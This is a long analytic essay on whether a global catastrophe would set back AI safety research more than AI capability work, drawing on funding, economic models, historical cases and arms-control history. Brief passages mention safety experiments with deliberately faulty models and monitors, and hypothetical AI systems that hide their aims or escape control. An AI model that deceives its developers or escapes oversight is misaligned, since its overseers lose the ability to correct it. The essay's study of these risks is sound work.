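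A global catastrophe would probably harm AI safety funding more than the collapse of FTX did. When FTX failed, the rest of the economy kept working. Researchers who lost grants could look for jobs at AI companies, and Open Philanthropy still had billions of dollars. The release of ChatGPT in the same month brought the field new attention, and the British government's £100 million came the following year. After a large war, other donors might be poorer too, banks might be shut and officials might have no time for AI.

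FTX's creditors had a claim on its gifts because the company had gone bankrupt after misusing its customers' money. If a war made an honest donor's shares crash, the donor would have less to give the next year, but charities would keep what they had already received. A group with two years of funding in the bank could therefore survive a crash that ruined its backer, provided the bank also survived.

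### What could soften a crash

Funders can maintain their grants after a crash by spending their reserves faster. The invented fund could keep its grants at $500 million a year by giving away 8.6% of its remaining $5.8 billion instead of 5%. Even if its investments earned nothing, the money would last more than eleven years. A funder who expects AGI within five years has little reason to save money for later, though other considerations also affect how fast funders should spend.

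A fund can also reduce its grants more gradually by basing them on the average value of its assets over three years. The invented fund would then grant $430 million in the year of the crash, $360 million the next year and $290 million the year after that, if prices stayed low. Its grantees would have two years to find other backers.

A fund that spends its reserves after a crash has to sell more shares while they are cheap, and it risks missing later gains. The FTX bankruptcy is an extreme example of gains missed by selling early. FTX had bought a stake in Anthropic for $500 million, and its bankruptcy estate sold that stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. This was a good return, and creditors needed the money, but Anthropic is now worth many times what it was then. A fund should probably still sell after a crash if it expects grants to do much more good now than later.

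Government money could rise as private money falls. In 2009, during a deep recession, the American stimulus law gave about $10 billion to the National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research. A government could do the same for AI safety, particularly if AI had played a part in the disaster. But the money would probably arrive slowly and go to universities and official institutes rather than to independent groups that criticise the government. After a war or a pandemic, AI safety would have to compete for funding with rebuilding, hospitals and defence.

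A crash in AI shares would also leave AI companies with less to spend on making their systems more powerful. Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its public offering and raised $81.3 billion. At a price 60% lower, the same number of shares would have raised $32.5 billion. If the crash cut capability research by more than it cut safety research, it could reduce AI risk overall.

A crash would affect the companies later than the grantees, though. Anthropic estimates that it will keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a concurrent private sale, according to Zinner. That would cover the roughly $71 billion of its contractual commitments that fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, with $46 billion left over. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) also reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, based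 on Anthropic's October filing, and the company would still owe that rent if its shares collapsed. For a year or more after a crash, a company in this position could keep training larger models while grant-funded safety groups were already laying people off.

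## Whether a setback slows AI capability more than AI safety research

A catastrophe that slowed all AI research would give safety researchers more years before AGI, but they might get much less done in each one. Suppose AGI needs 10 units of capability work, and capability and safety work each advance by one unit a year. Without a catastrophe, AGI arrives after 10 years, and researchers have done 10 units of safety work by then. Now suppose a war halves the pace of capability work and cuts the pace of safety work by three quarters. AGI then takes 20 years, but researchers do only 5 units of safety work before it arrives.

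In a simple model, AGI would take 10 years without a setback, and researchers would do one unit of safety work a year. If a setback cuts capability work to a fraction c of its normal pace and safety work to a fraction s, AGI takes 10/c years and researchers do 10 × s/c units of safety work before it arrives. This is more than the original 10 units only if s is greater than c. If both kinds of work slow by the same proportion, AGI comes later but the world is no better prepared for it.

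### Yudkowsky's case for slower growth

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that slower economic growth would probably be good for AI safety. He expected the long-run future to depend on whether people first built AI with goals that are good for humanity, which he called Friendly AI, or AI without such goals. He thought the hardest part of building Friendly AI would be developing a theory of how an AI can keep its goals while repeatedly improving itself. That would take a long series of insights, each building on the last, and extra researchers would do little to speed it up. Developers of unfriendly AI could try many designs at once and combine the pieces that worked, so they would gain more from extra researchers, and probably from extra computing power too.

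Economic growth funds more research on both safety theory and unfriendly AI, but it can speed up unfriendly AI more. In an invented example, the theory needs ten insights in sequence, each taking two years however many people work on it, while unfriendly AI needs 1,000 researcher-years of work in any order. With 50 researchers working on unfriendly AI, both are ready after 20 years. If a boom doubles the number of researchers, unfriendly AI arrives after 10 years, when the theorists have had only five of their ten insights. If a slump halves the number, unfriendly AI takes 40 years, and the theorists finish 20 years before it arrives.

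Yudkowsky asked whether a conscientious person should pass up chances to help the economy grow. He would have preferred unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035. He was not proposing that anyone damage the economy, and he thought doing so would achieve little and carry its own risks.

The slump in this example helps only because the theorists still have an insight every two years. A catastrophe might slow them too. If hunger, blackouts or conscription meant that each insight took eight years, they would again have only five when unfriendly AI arrived after 40 years.

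### Replies to Yudkowsky

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, granted most of Yudkowsky's assumptions but thought that economic growth would help sequential work. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher with a self-driving car, for instance, can work during the hours once spent driving. One person can then do a series of tasks that would otherwise have been split among several people, each of whom would have had to learn the background first. On Grace's view, a setback would particularly harm research that depends on long trains of thought. A theorist who spends three of five working days finding food and fuel takes two and a half times as long to reach each insight.

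Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, thought Yudkowsky's argument relied on too many doubtful claims. He listed five:

- The kind of AI that people build matters more than anything else for future welfare.
- They will build it quite soon, and relevant work has already begun.
- The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals.
- The main difficulty with that theory is that the insights have to come in sequence.
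- A 1% boost to the economy in one year noticeably changes how far AI researchers work in parallel.

Christiano saw no reason to give any of these claims more than a 50% chance. Five 50% chances multiply to about 3%, and he put the probability of all five being true below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that almost anything looks unlikely when split into enough steps. He thought the second claim was irrelevant, treated the third and fourth as one, and gave the remaining three probabilities that multiply to between a half and two-thirds.

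Christiano also favoured growth because it speeds up most of what people are trying to do, including science, education and government, but speeds up wars and accidents by less, and natural disasters not at all. A faster-growing world would therefore go through fewer wars and disasters before reaching any given technology. A setback would have the opposite effect, because it would slow deliberate work while these dangers continued at much the same rate. Yudkowsky accepted that other benefits of growth might outweigh his argument, but wanted at least one plausible example of how they would make AI safer.

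Other people questioned whether slower growth would slow AI at all. Research is such a small part of the world economy that it can expand while the rest shrinks. One commenter gave the example of a new cold war between the United States and China, which would slow economic growth but greatly speed up research on technologies with military uses. In the model, c could then rise above 1. If rivalry raised the pace of capability work by a quarter, AGI would arrive after 8 years, and safety researchers working at their normal pace would have done only 8 units of work.

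Another commenter doubted that safety work was more sequential than capability work. In their view, chip companies already had as much money as they could use, so they had probably exhausted the gains from working in parallel, whereas safety researchers had not. None of these people had measured how sequential either kind of work was. The claim that safety work is more sequential also depends on it being mostly theory, which is less true now than in 2013.

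### Safety research without supercomputers

Losing the world's data centres would hardly slow AI safety researchers if they needed only books and their own thinking. David Denkenberger, an engineer who works on how to feed people after disasters, discussed this in 2019 after posting a draft paper online about preparing for the loss of electricity and industry, for example in a solar storm. The published version, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), compares the value of such preparations with that of AI safety work.

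A commenter objected that losing industry might improve humanity's long-run prospects, because it would hurt capability research much more than safety research. Denkenberger replied that a world without industry could support far fewer researchers, and that they would "just be doing math on paper".

Denkenberger's reply now looks stronger than the objection, because much safety research in 2026 consists of experiments on large models, which cannot be done on paper. Researchers trace which parts of a network produce a certain behaviour, train models with hidden faults to see whether auditors can find them, or test whether one model can detect misbehaviour in another.

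*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that many alignment experiments need AI models, and that experiments on the wrong kind of model may be less relevant to the systems that eventually matter. Theorists and policy researchers could keep working without data centres, but they would lose the experimental results they use to check whether their ideas work.

The objection is more convincing for a partial loss of computing, because most safety experiments need far less computing than training a leading model does. Suppose training a leading model takes 100,000 chips for several months, and a safety experiment takes 100 chips. If a disaster left only 10,000 working chips, no company could train a bigger model in a reasonable time, but safety researchers could run 100 experiments at once on existing models. The researchers would have to survive and keep their funding,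 and whoever controlled the chips would have to let them use the chips.

A milder shortage could slow safety work more than capability work, because companies that own their chips would keep using them while safety groups outside those companies paid more to rent chips. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour per chip, a $1 million grant buys 500,000 hours. At triple that price, the grant buys about 167,000. An AI company with its own data centre still has the same number of hours, although its safety team may have to compete harder for them.

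After a total loss of industry, progress in both AI capability and AI safety would be close to zero, and the difference between them would matter little until people had rebuilt the power grid and the chip factories. The few remaining safety theorists might make some progress in the meantime. But capability researchers can also work on paper, and any new ideas they had for more powerful systems could be used once chips were available again.

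### Which losses last

In the examples so far, the shock lasts until AGI arrives. If research recovers sooner, the speed of recovery can matter more than the size of the initial drop. Suppose the war again halves capability work and cuts safety work by three quarters, but only for four years. AGI then arrives after 12 years, by which time researchers have done 9 units of safety work, one fewer than without the war. If safety work takes eight years to recover while capability work still takes four, the total falls to 6.

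German science recovered much better from losing buildings than from losing people. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists with those of bombing in the Second World War. Losing 10% of scientists cut output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies), and the reduction lasted. Losing 10% of physical capital, meaning buildings and equipment, temporarily cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations. Dismissing star scientists did the most damage, because they attract other successful scientists.

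Capability research depends heavily on equipment, whereas a safety group may consist of twenty people and some rented computing power. If losing researchers does more lasting harm than losing equipment, as it did in German science, a war that destroyed the same proportion of researchers and data centres would set safety work back for longer. But capability teams could also lose star scientists, and a modern chip factory is much harder to replace than a 1940s university laboratory because it relies on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make.

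The German figures may also understate the harm from deaths, because many of the scientists who lost their posts carried on working in Britain or America. Those countries gained some of the skills that Germany lost, which would not happen if the researchers had died in a war.

Survivors can also lose touch with one another. The First World War split the scientific world into two camps. Foreign journals arrived late, conferences admitted scientists from only one side, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German colleagues. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) traced the effects in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, using lists of the world's university scientists and the contents of 160 leading journals. The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall in this way, so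 scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than refusing to cite it.

Iaria and colleagues then compared fields that had relied on the other camp's best research, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on research from home, such as American biology. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Neither deaths among scientists nor general wartime disruption explained the gap. The most productive scientists lost the most, and access to the top 1% of research mattered at least twice as much as access to the top 3%.

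Such a complete break is less likely now that researchers can read one another's work online, but political barriers can still do harm. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* reports a fall in the research impact, measured by citations, of American scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China. Their work may have got worse, or other scientists may have become less willing to cite it.

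A split between America and China would probably hurt safety research more than capability research. Leading AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret, so a split would cut their rivals off from less. Safety researchers publish more of their work, and many of those outside the companies experiment on models that anyone can download, including some Chinese ones. This is an inference from how the two fields work today, and a government that took over AI research might also make safety work secret.

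### What Covid-19 did to other research

The Covid-19 pandemic left laboratories intact and most scientists alive, so it is a better guide to disasters that mainly interrupt and divert research than to those that destroy laboratories and kill many scientists. For *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021) surveyed nearly 7,000 senior scientists in the United States and Europe. In April 2020 the scientists were working about 7 hours a week less than before the pandemic, but by January 2021 they were working only about 2 hours less.

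New projects fell more than working hours. Scientists who did no Covid research published 9% fewer papers in 2020 than in 2019, but started 36% fewer projects, or about one fewer each, when three a year is normal. Those who did work on Covid reported almost no change. Published papers are therefore a poor early sign of the damage, since many come from projects started before the disaster. If AGI were five years away, the missing projects would have been due to produce results just before it arrived. The scientists chose whether to respond and reported their own figures, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

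*The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research in the life sciences* (Riccaboni and Verginer, 2022) tracked more than 28,000 narrow topics across 3.6 million papers from 2019 and 2020. Publications on topics closely related to Covid rose 6.5-fold on average, while those on unrelated topics fell by 10–12%. Publications about clinical trials fell by 24%. Some of the rise in Covid publications may be due to journals rushing those papers into print.

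Diversion to Covid work may not be the main reason that other research fell. Farji-Brener and Amador-Vargas (2023), in *Collateral damage*, found an abrupt drop in publication rates in every area they checked, including non-medical ones. They had expected other medical research to lose the most, because it was the most obvious source of people and money for Covid work. General disruption could have caused the drop across all areas even if nobody had changed topic.

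In the spring of 2020, researchers who needed laboratories lost the most working time and those in "pen-and-paper" fields lost the least, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Has Covid-19 Shaped Scientists—and the Future of Science?* *Using Scientific Articles on COVID-19 to Introduce the Nature of Scientific Knowledge* also notes that computer science was among the least affected fields. Capability and safety research both belong mostly to computer science, so this gives neither an advantage. Computer scientists may still have started fewer new projects, since Gao and colleagues found that new projects fell by similar amounts in nearly every field.

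Capability and safety research might still differ in how many people leave. An AI company has commercial reasons to keep its engineers on the same task. Many safety researchers chose their work because they wanted to prevent catastrophes, and after a pandemic some of them might switch to pandemic prevention.

Even so, a brief loss as small as the one in the life sciences would matter little. If safety work ran 12% below its normal pace for two years while capability work continued as usual, researchers would do 9.76 units of safety work before AGI instead of 10.

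### Chips, shortages and catching up

A catastrophe could hold back capability research mainly because so few places make AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced processors, and South Korea's SK Hynix makes more than half of the fast memory that AI chips need. An invasion, a blockade or a long power cut in Taiwan or South Korea could stop most of the world's supply.

In 2026, fighting in the Middle East disrupted part of this supply chain by stopping shipments of helium from Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use for cooling and finding leaks. Helium has no good substitute. About 200 special helium containers were stuck near the strait. South Korea had bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025, and chipmakers could store only about six weeks' supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *the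 global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*.

By late March the shortage had begun to affect some production in technology supply chains, according to Reuters' *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production* (2026). Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant quoted in Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*, warned of "a tsunami coming". But TechInsights' industry newsletter, *The Chip Insider*, reported that after ten weeks the disruption had made little difference to chipmakers' costs and the Korean companies did not appear to be running short. TSMC had several suppliers and large stocks, and it recycles 80–90% of the helium it uses.

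If helium had run short, chipmakers might have given priority to AI chips because they earn more on them, according to a Bloomberg Economics analyst cited by Tom's Hardware. So a catastrophe that made chips scarce could hurt makers of cars and phones long before it slowed AI companies.

Losing TSMC's factories would be far worse than losing a third of the helium, because other companies would need years to replace their output. But the chips already in data centres elsewhere would keep working. If AI companies owned 10 million chips and were adding 5 million a year, a four-year halt in production would leave them with 10 million instead of 30 million, ignoring breakdowns. That would slow the training of larger models considerably, but researchers could still find ways to get more out of the chips they had, and those methods would make the next generation of chips more dangerous when production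 resumed.

A catastrophe could also stop capability research without destroying chips or even halting their production. For example, a pandemic might keep engineers at home, or a power grid failure might shut down data centres. When work resumed, developers would have much more computing power than their latest models were designed to use, which AI researchers call a hardware overhang. This would let capability research catch up quickly, whereas safety research might have no similar accumulated resource to draw on.

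Suppose that, in the model, the disaster stops both kinds of work for five years. In the sixth year, AI companies use their stockpiled chips to do 6 units of capability work, while safety researchers do their usual 1 unit. After that, both kinds of work proceed at 1 unit a year. Because capability work has caught up, AGI still arrives after 10 years, as it would have without the disaster, but with only 5 units of safety work done instead of 10.

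According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, cheap, plentiful hardware is also worrying because it would let more organisations build very powerful AI, including small ones that could not afford a safety team. A disaster that destroyed chips as well as halting research would avoid this problem, although rebuilding would also restore the industry's capacity to make chips.

### Risks that build up during a delay

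Even if a setback gave safety researchers more useful time, humanity would face other dangers for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* explains this trade-off using Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, builds up with every year that humanity is exposed to it. A step risk comes with a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. If that AI turned out well, it might help remove the state risks, so delaying it could prolong humanity's exposure to them.

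If these other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, the chance over a 20-year delay is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. To break even, the delay must cut AI risk by slightly less than 2 percentage points, because a disaster during the delay makes no difference in cases where AI would have caused a catastrophe anyway. If AI risk was 10% to begin with, a cut of about 1.8 points would be enough.

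Whether 0.1% is realistic depends on which dangers remain after a setback. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that put the state risks much lower. Ord gives nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century, and natural disasters and natural pandemics about 1 in 10,000 each. Together these come to about 0.003% a year. At that rate, a 20-year delay would add about 0.06 percentage points of existential risk, and a 1,000-year delay would add about 3.

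This weakens Denkenberger's objection in the 2019 exchange that a long loss of industry would expose humanity to more supervolcanoes and asteroids. By Ord's figures, the natural risk over 1,000 years is only about 1 in 1,000, although a society without industry might be less able to survive such a disaster than the society Ord had in mind.

New technologies account for most of the risk that doesn't come from AI. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, many still unforeseen, combine to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that is a little under 0.1% a year. But a setback that slowed AI would probably slow biotechnology as well. If the danger comes from technologies not yet invented, they would arrive later too, and the delay would add little risk. If people can already make the pathogens, the danger recurs every year, and the added risk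 is closer to the full 0.1% a year.

The benefit of delay is even harder to estimate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that AI risk would have been about 50% if superintelligence had arrived in 2022, and that each further year of alignment research cuts it by about one percentage point. That is roughly 300 times the yearly state risk, so on these numbers delay would reduce overall risk. But the guess assumes that safety research continues normally during the delay, which a catastrophe would make unlikely.

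The table applies the guess to the opening example, so each unit of safety work cuts AI risk by one percentage point. Capability work runs at half its normal pace throughout, so AGI takes 20 years instead of 10. At 0.1% a year, the ten extra years add about one percentage point of risk from other causes.

| Pace of safety work | Safety work before AGI | Change in AI risk | Other risk added | Net change |
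|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of normal | 5 units | +5 points | +1 point | +6 points |
| 50% | 10 units | 0 | +1 point | +1 point |
| 55% | 11 units | −1 point | +1 point | 0 |
| 75% | 15 units | −5 points | +1 point | −4 points |
| 100% | 20 units | −10 points | +1 point | −9 points |

If capability work keeps 50% of its normal pace, safety work has to keep 55% to break even. The last column varies mostly with how well safety research survives, and very little with the other dangers.

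That would change if the catastrophe left survivors much less able to withstand a second disaster, for example because they had little spare food, damaged hospitals and hostile neighbours. If the other risk rose to 0.5% a year, ten extra years would add about 4.9 percentage points, and safety work would have to keep about 75% of its normal pace to break even.

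## Politics, cooperation and values after a catastrophe

Safety research helps only if developers use it, but the break-even calculation treats each unit of safety work as equally useful whoever builds AGI. A government that fears losing a race may decide it has no time for more tests. In the table's best case, safety work keeps its normal pace and overall risk falls by nine percentage points. But if the disaster also leaves two hostile states racing each other, and their developers use only half of the research, the 20 units of safety work do no more good than the original 10, and overall risk rises by one point. AI could become more dangerous in this way even if AI safety organisations lost no funding.

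### How the politics could get worse

Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering in the far future, made an early version of this argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). He expected that governments would build AGI slowly and make room for many people's values if they cooperated, but would build whatever worked first if they were in a race.

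Tomasik looked at nuclear weapons to see what starts such races. The United States began the Manhattan Project, which needed over 130,000 people, during the Second World War. India's programme followed conflict with China, and Pakistan's followed its 1971 war with India. Tomasik concluded that war tends to speed up technology, make governments take more risks to get it first, and leave enemies too hostile to cooperate.

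He thought that pandemics and financial collapses would do similar harm by making war more likely. The evidence for this is weaker, since historians do not usually blame a major war on the 1918 influenza. Colin Rust, commenting on Beckstead's GiveWell post, saw a link in the other direction, because the First World War arguably caused or worsened both the influenza and the Second World War.

Even a regional war can damage cooperation between great powers. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. The two countries extended it in 2021, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine the next year derailed hopes for a replacement, according to The Public's Radio's *For the first time in decades*. When New START expired in February 2026, no treaty limited these weapons for the first time since 1972, as the Federation of American Scientists'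 *The Aftermath* notes. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) adds that the two sides were not negotiating new limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cites reports that they had agreed to keep talking, but predicts that both will deploy more weapons.

Beckstead worried that a catastrophe could hit the leading open societies hardest and so shift power towards authoritarian states. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expected people to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas after a catastrophe.

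Democracy and cooperation can fail separately, though. A democracy ran the Manhattan Project, and two frightened democracies could race to build AGI. A dictatorship and a democracy might avoid such a race if they trusted each other's inspectors.

Bad politics before AGI could also outlast the conditions that caused it. Dictatorships have often fallen because soldiers or officials stopped obeying, but a ruler whose AI systems did those jobs would need far fewer people's consent. Denkenberger raised two dangers in a comment on OscarD's *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A damaged world might be more likely to fall under a global totalitarian government that nobody could remove. Even a temporary decline in values could also shape AGI, which could then make the worse values permanent. For example, if democracy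 needed 60 years to recover and AGI arrived after 40, the recovery would come too late to prevent this.

Even someone who accepts all this might not choose to fund disaster prevention. Tomasik thought that promoting agreement over AGI directly would do more good. The discussion of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* includes a similar objection, that the best ways to prevent deaths in a nuclear war are unlikely to also be the best ways to improve the values that shape AI afterwards. Tomasik later stopped supporting any work on existential risks other than AI, because some of these risks could cause extinction, which he thought might prevent a great deal of suffering in space. This reason concerns extinction, so it doesn't weaken his argument about races.

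### Whether democracy and good values would recover

OscarD thinks MacAskill and Beckstead are too confident that values would get worse. OscarD imagines a nuclear war followed by a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and the world's population falls below one billion. The places likely to cope best are far from the targets, near the sea and able to grow more food than they eat. OscarD lists Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa, all of which are unusually democratic. OscarD made the list partly by asking AI models, but also quotes a study that names Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the most resilient island nations.

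This is a good reply if the disaster destroys the Northern Hemisphere's industry. After a smaller war, the United States and China might still have the data centres and engineers to build AGI within a few years, in which case the survival of New Zealand's parliament would make little difference.

OscarD also asked how often democracy has appeared independently. The AI model Claude compiled a list of 74 major civilisations and scored each for how democratic it was and how much earlier democracies had influenced it. OscarD checked the borderline cases and counted about four independent origins, in ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois confederacy and Tlaxcala in what is now Mexico. At that rate, 36 isolated societies would have about an 86% chance of producing at least one democracy. OscarD calls this weak evidence, partly because the scores are rough.

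One democracy among 36 societies would not help much unless it became powerful. OscarD expects that it might, because institutions that include many people in government seem to help economies grow, so democracies should industrialise sooner. If recovery took decades or centuries rather than millennia, people might also remember democracy and want it back. Tomasik was less sure, because he thought military competition would force societies to develop technology but not to become democratic. He gave China as an example of a technologically advanced country that is not a democracy.

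The deeper disagreement is over whether today's world is unusually good. MacAskill thinks it is more democratic than it would probably be if history ran again. If so, a society that rebuilt itself would probably be closer to the average, and therefore worse. Suppose the average possible civilisation scores 50 out of 100 for its values and today's scores 70. If the survivors kept 60% of that 20-point advantage, the new civilisation's expected score would be 62. If today's world were only average, there would be no expected loss.

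MacAskill defended this view in an online discussion of his draft about catastrophes that strike after advanced AI exists. He also said that others had challenged it, that he did not think the case for it was very strong, and that people have obvious reasons to be biased towards their own society. One commenter offered some support, arguing that a world government would probably prevent many wars, so the civilisations that suffer catastrophes are more likely to be decentralised and liberal, and these have more to lose. Another thought that starting again might not be so bad, because survivors could see how earlier institutions had failed and would no longer be stuck with them.

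In *Odds of recovering values after collapse* (2022), Aldred asked readers to imagine 100 worlds in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers, and to guess how many end up with better, similar or worse values. One person guessed 55% better and 45% worse. Another thought the last few centuries could easily have gone worse, for instance if the Nazi or Soviet empire had dominated the world. A third replied that a different dominant culture might have adopted a more equal economy or given up meat much earlier.

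We have only one history to study, so nobody can say with much confidence how today's world ranks among those that could have developed. OscarD expects values after a recovery to be about as good as today's, and MacAskill expects them to be worse, but neither is very confident. For AI risk, a few specific habits, such as whether a government lets critics speak and lets foreign inspectors in, probably matter more than how good values are overall.

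### Arms control after the Cuban missile crisis

In the optimistic case, a disaster frightens people into building institutions and behaving more cautiously. Tomasik took this possibility seriously, citing the Robbers Cave study of 1954, in which two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp began to cooperate once they had to solve shared problems. He also noted that governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another one. But he thought one war more often leads to the next, and the Cold War began within a few years of the United Nations' founding.

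The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a better example for the optimists. The United States and the Soviet Union had argued about banning nuclear tests since the 1950s. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003), the main obstacle was inspections, which Soviet leaders saw as a cover for spying. In September 1961 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban that needed no inspections because it covered only tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union refused. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

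In June 1963, after the crisis, the two governments set up a hotline. The next month the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. His government had rejected a similar offer less than two years earlier. Negotiators finished the treaty in ten days. The crisis contributed to the treaty, but the public was also already angry about radioactive fallout from the tests.

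To win the Joint Chiefs of Staff's support for the treaty, Kennedy promised an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for weapons laboratories. Underground testing continued for another three decades. Kimball and Boese also think that ending the most visible explosions weakened public pressure for a complete ban. Governments did not agree on one until 1996, and it has never come into force.

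Both nuclear stockpiles kept growing after the Cuban missile crisis. The American stockpile peaked at 31,225 weapons in 1967 and the Soviet one at around 45,000 in 1986, according to Discover's *Numbers*. The Soviet diplomat Arkady Shevchenko, in a memoir excerpted in Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, wrote that the crisis settled the argument in favour of more and better nuclear weapons, and that a colleague would ask "Remember Cuba?" whenever someone objected in later years.

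Shevchenko may have overstated the importance of the crisis. Macmillan's *The Arms Race and the Nuclear Brink*, a textbook account, puts the start of the build-up earlier, when Kennedy increased American missile numbers fivefold and the Soviet Union responded. The humiliation in Cuba probably strengthened a policy that Soviet leaders had already begun.

The same fright led to cooperation on testing within ten months, but also helped to justify a larger arsenal for decades. The two countries did not agree to limit their strategic weapons until 1972. A similar scare over AI might lead governments to ban one visible and unpopular practice while spending more on the rest of the technology.

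The crisis was also a near miss that left cities, governments and diplomatic services intact, so officials could act on what they had learned. After a nuclear war, survivors would have had a far stronger reason to disarm but would have been far less able to negotiate.

### Preparedness after Covid-19

MacAskill does not expect survivors to become much better prepared. In the discussion of his draft, he said he did not think the 1918 Spanish flu had made people more prepared for Covid-19. A commenter disagreed, saying the response to Covid was probably better than it would have been without earlier pandemics, and cited how quickly scientists had developed vaccines.

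The Covid vaccines are better evidence that people learned from recent outbreaks than that they learned from the Spanish flu. Several used a method of stabilising a viral protein that scientists had developed while studying MERS, a related virus discovered in 2012. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea changed its rules to allow emergency approval of tests, which helped it test people for Covid early. But American guidance from 2007 on closing schools during a pandemic did draw on studies of how different cities had responded to the Spanish flu.

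If people remember the lessons of a catastrophe for five or ten years but forget them over a century, forgetting matters less to anyone who expects AGI soon. But political interest in preventing pandemics faded faster than that after Covid. In 2022 the Biden administration asked Congress for about $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress did not provide it. The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that preparedness needed about $10 billion a year in extra international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up to help fill this gap, raised roughly $2 billion in its first two years. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled almost $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that was ready first during Covid.

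International agreements took longer and have lasted better so far. In 2024, members of the World Health Organization strengthened their rules on health emergencies, and in May 2025 they adopted a new pandemic agreement after more than three years of talks. They postponed its most disputed part, on how countries should share samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them. The United States pulled out of the talks before they ended, rejected the strengthened rules, and left the organisation in January 2026.

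Covid killed millions of people and disrupted almost every country, so governments had a clear warning. The lessons they learned were mostly technical, and the United States, the world's largest economy, withdrew from much of the cooperation. A much deadlier pandemic might have had a more lasting effect. The agreements won't be properly tested until the next pandemic, when they might still prove useful.

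### From one danger to another

Even if people learned lasting lessons about pandemics or nuclear weapons from a catastrophe, they might not become more careful with AI. Beckstead pointed out that people often mention the 1918 influenza when arguing for better protection against disease, but that it did much less to make them aware of the danger of nuclear weapons. He thought the harm of a catastrophe would far outweigh the benefit of better preparation against dangers of the same type.

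Sören Mindermann, a commenter on Beckstead's post, thought some lessons could apply more widely. He argued that many future catastrophes, unlike the 1918 influenza, would be failures of coordination between countries, and that people who had suffered from one such failure might work harder to avoid others. Beckstead replied that he doubted this, because failures of coordination had probably contributed to many terrible wars, yet those wars had not made countries much better at cooperating on climate change.

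Soviet history supports Beckstead. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet government agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. It later employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme, which it expanded in the 1970s after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. Its leaders had learned to fear nuclear war, but this did not make them cautious about biological weapons.

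Lessons from a catastrophe should carry over to AI more easily when the two dangers share a cause or a remedy. An engineered pandemic would give officials an obvious reason to restrict AI models that help people design germs, but not to worry about a model that hid its aims from its developers. Institutions may carry over to AI better than fear does. A hotline between two governments for nuclear emergencies could also be used to warn about an AI system that had escaped control, and inspectors trained to check missile sites would have some of the skills needed to check data centres.

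### How the cause matters

A deliberate attack is the type of catastrophe most likely to make politics worse, because it gives people an enemy. The victims may want to build powerful weapons first, including military AI, and may accept more secrecy and surveillance at home. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's powers to collect information. Some of these powers were due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept renewing them, and one of the best known, the power to collect business records, lasted until 2020. American democracy survived, but on most current forecasts a temporary measure that lasted 18 years would remain in force throughout the development of AGI.

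Accidents leave more room for cooperation. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster happened in April 1986, during the Cold War, and by September governments had agreed on a convention that requires countries to warn one another about nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union signed it even though it had at first hidden the disaster. The agreement was possible partly because every country with reactors could imagine having a similar accident. An accidental release from a laboratory might lead to similar cooperation on biological risks, unless the country responsible denied the release and others took the denial as hostile.

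Earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and natural pandemics have no attacker to punish, so rival countries can help each other without appearing weak. These disasters best fit Tomasik's idea of a common enemy. They also give people the least reason to fear new technology, so any benefit for AI safety would have to come through trust between governments.

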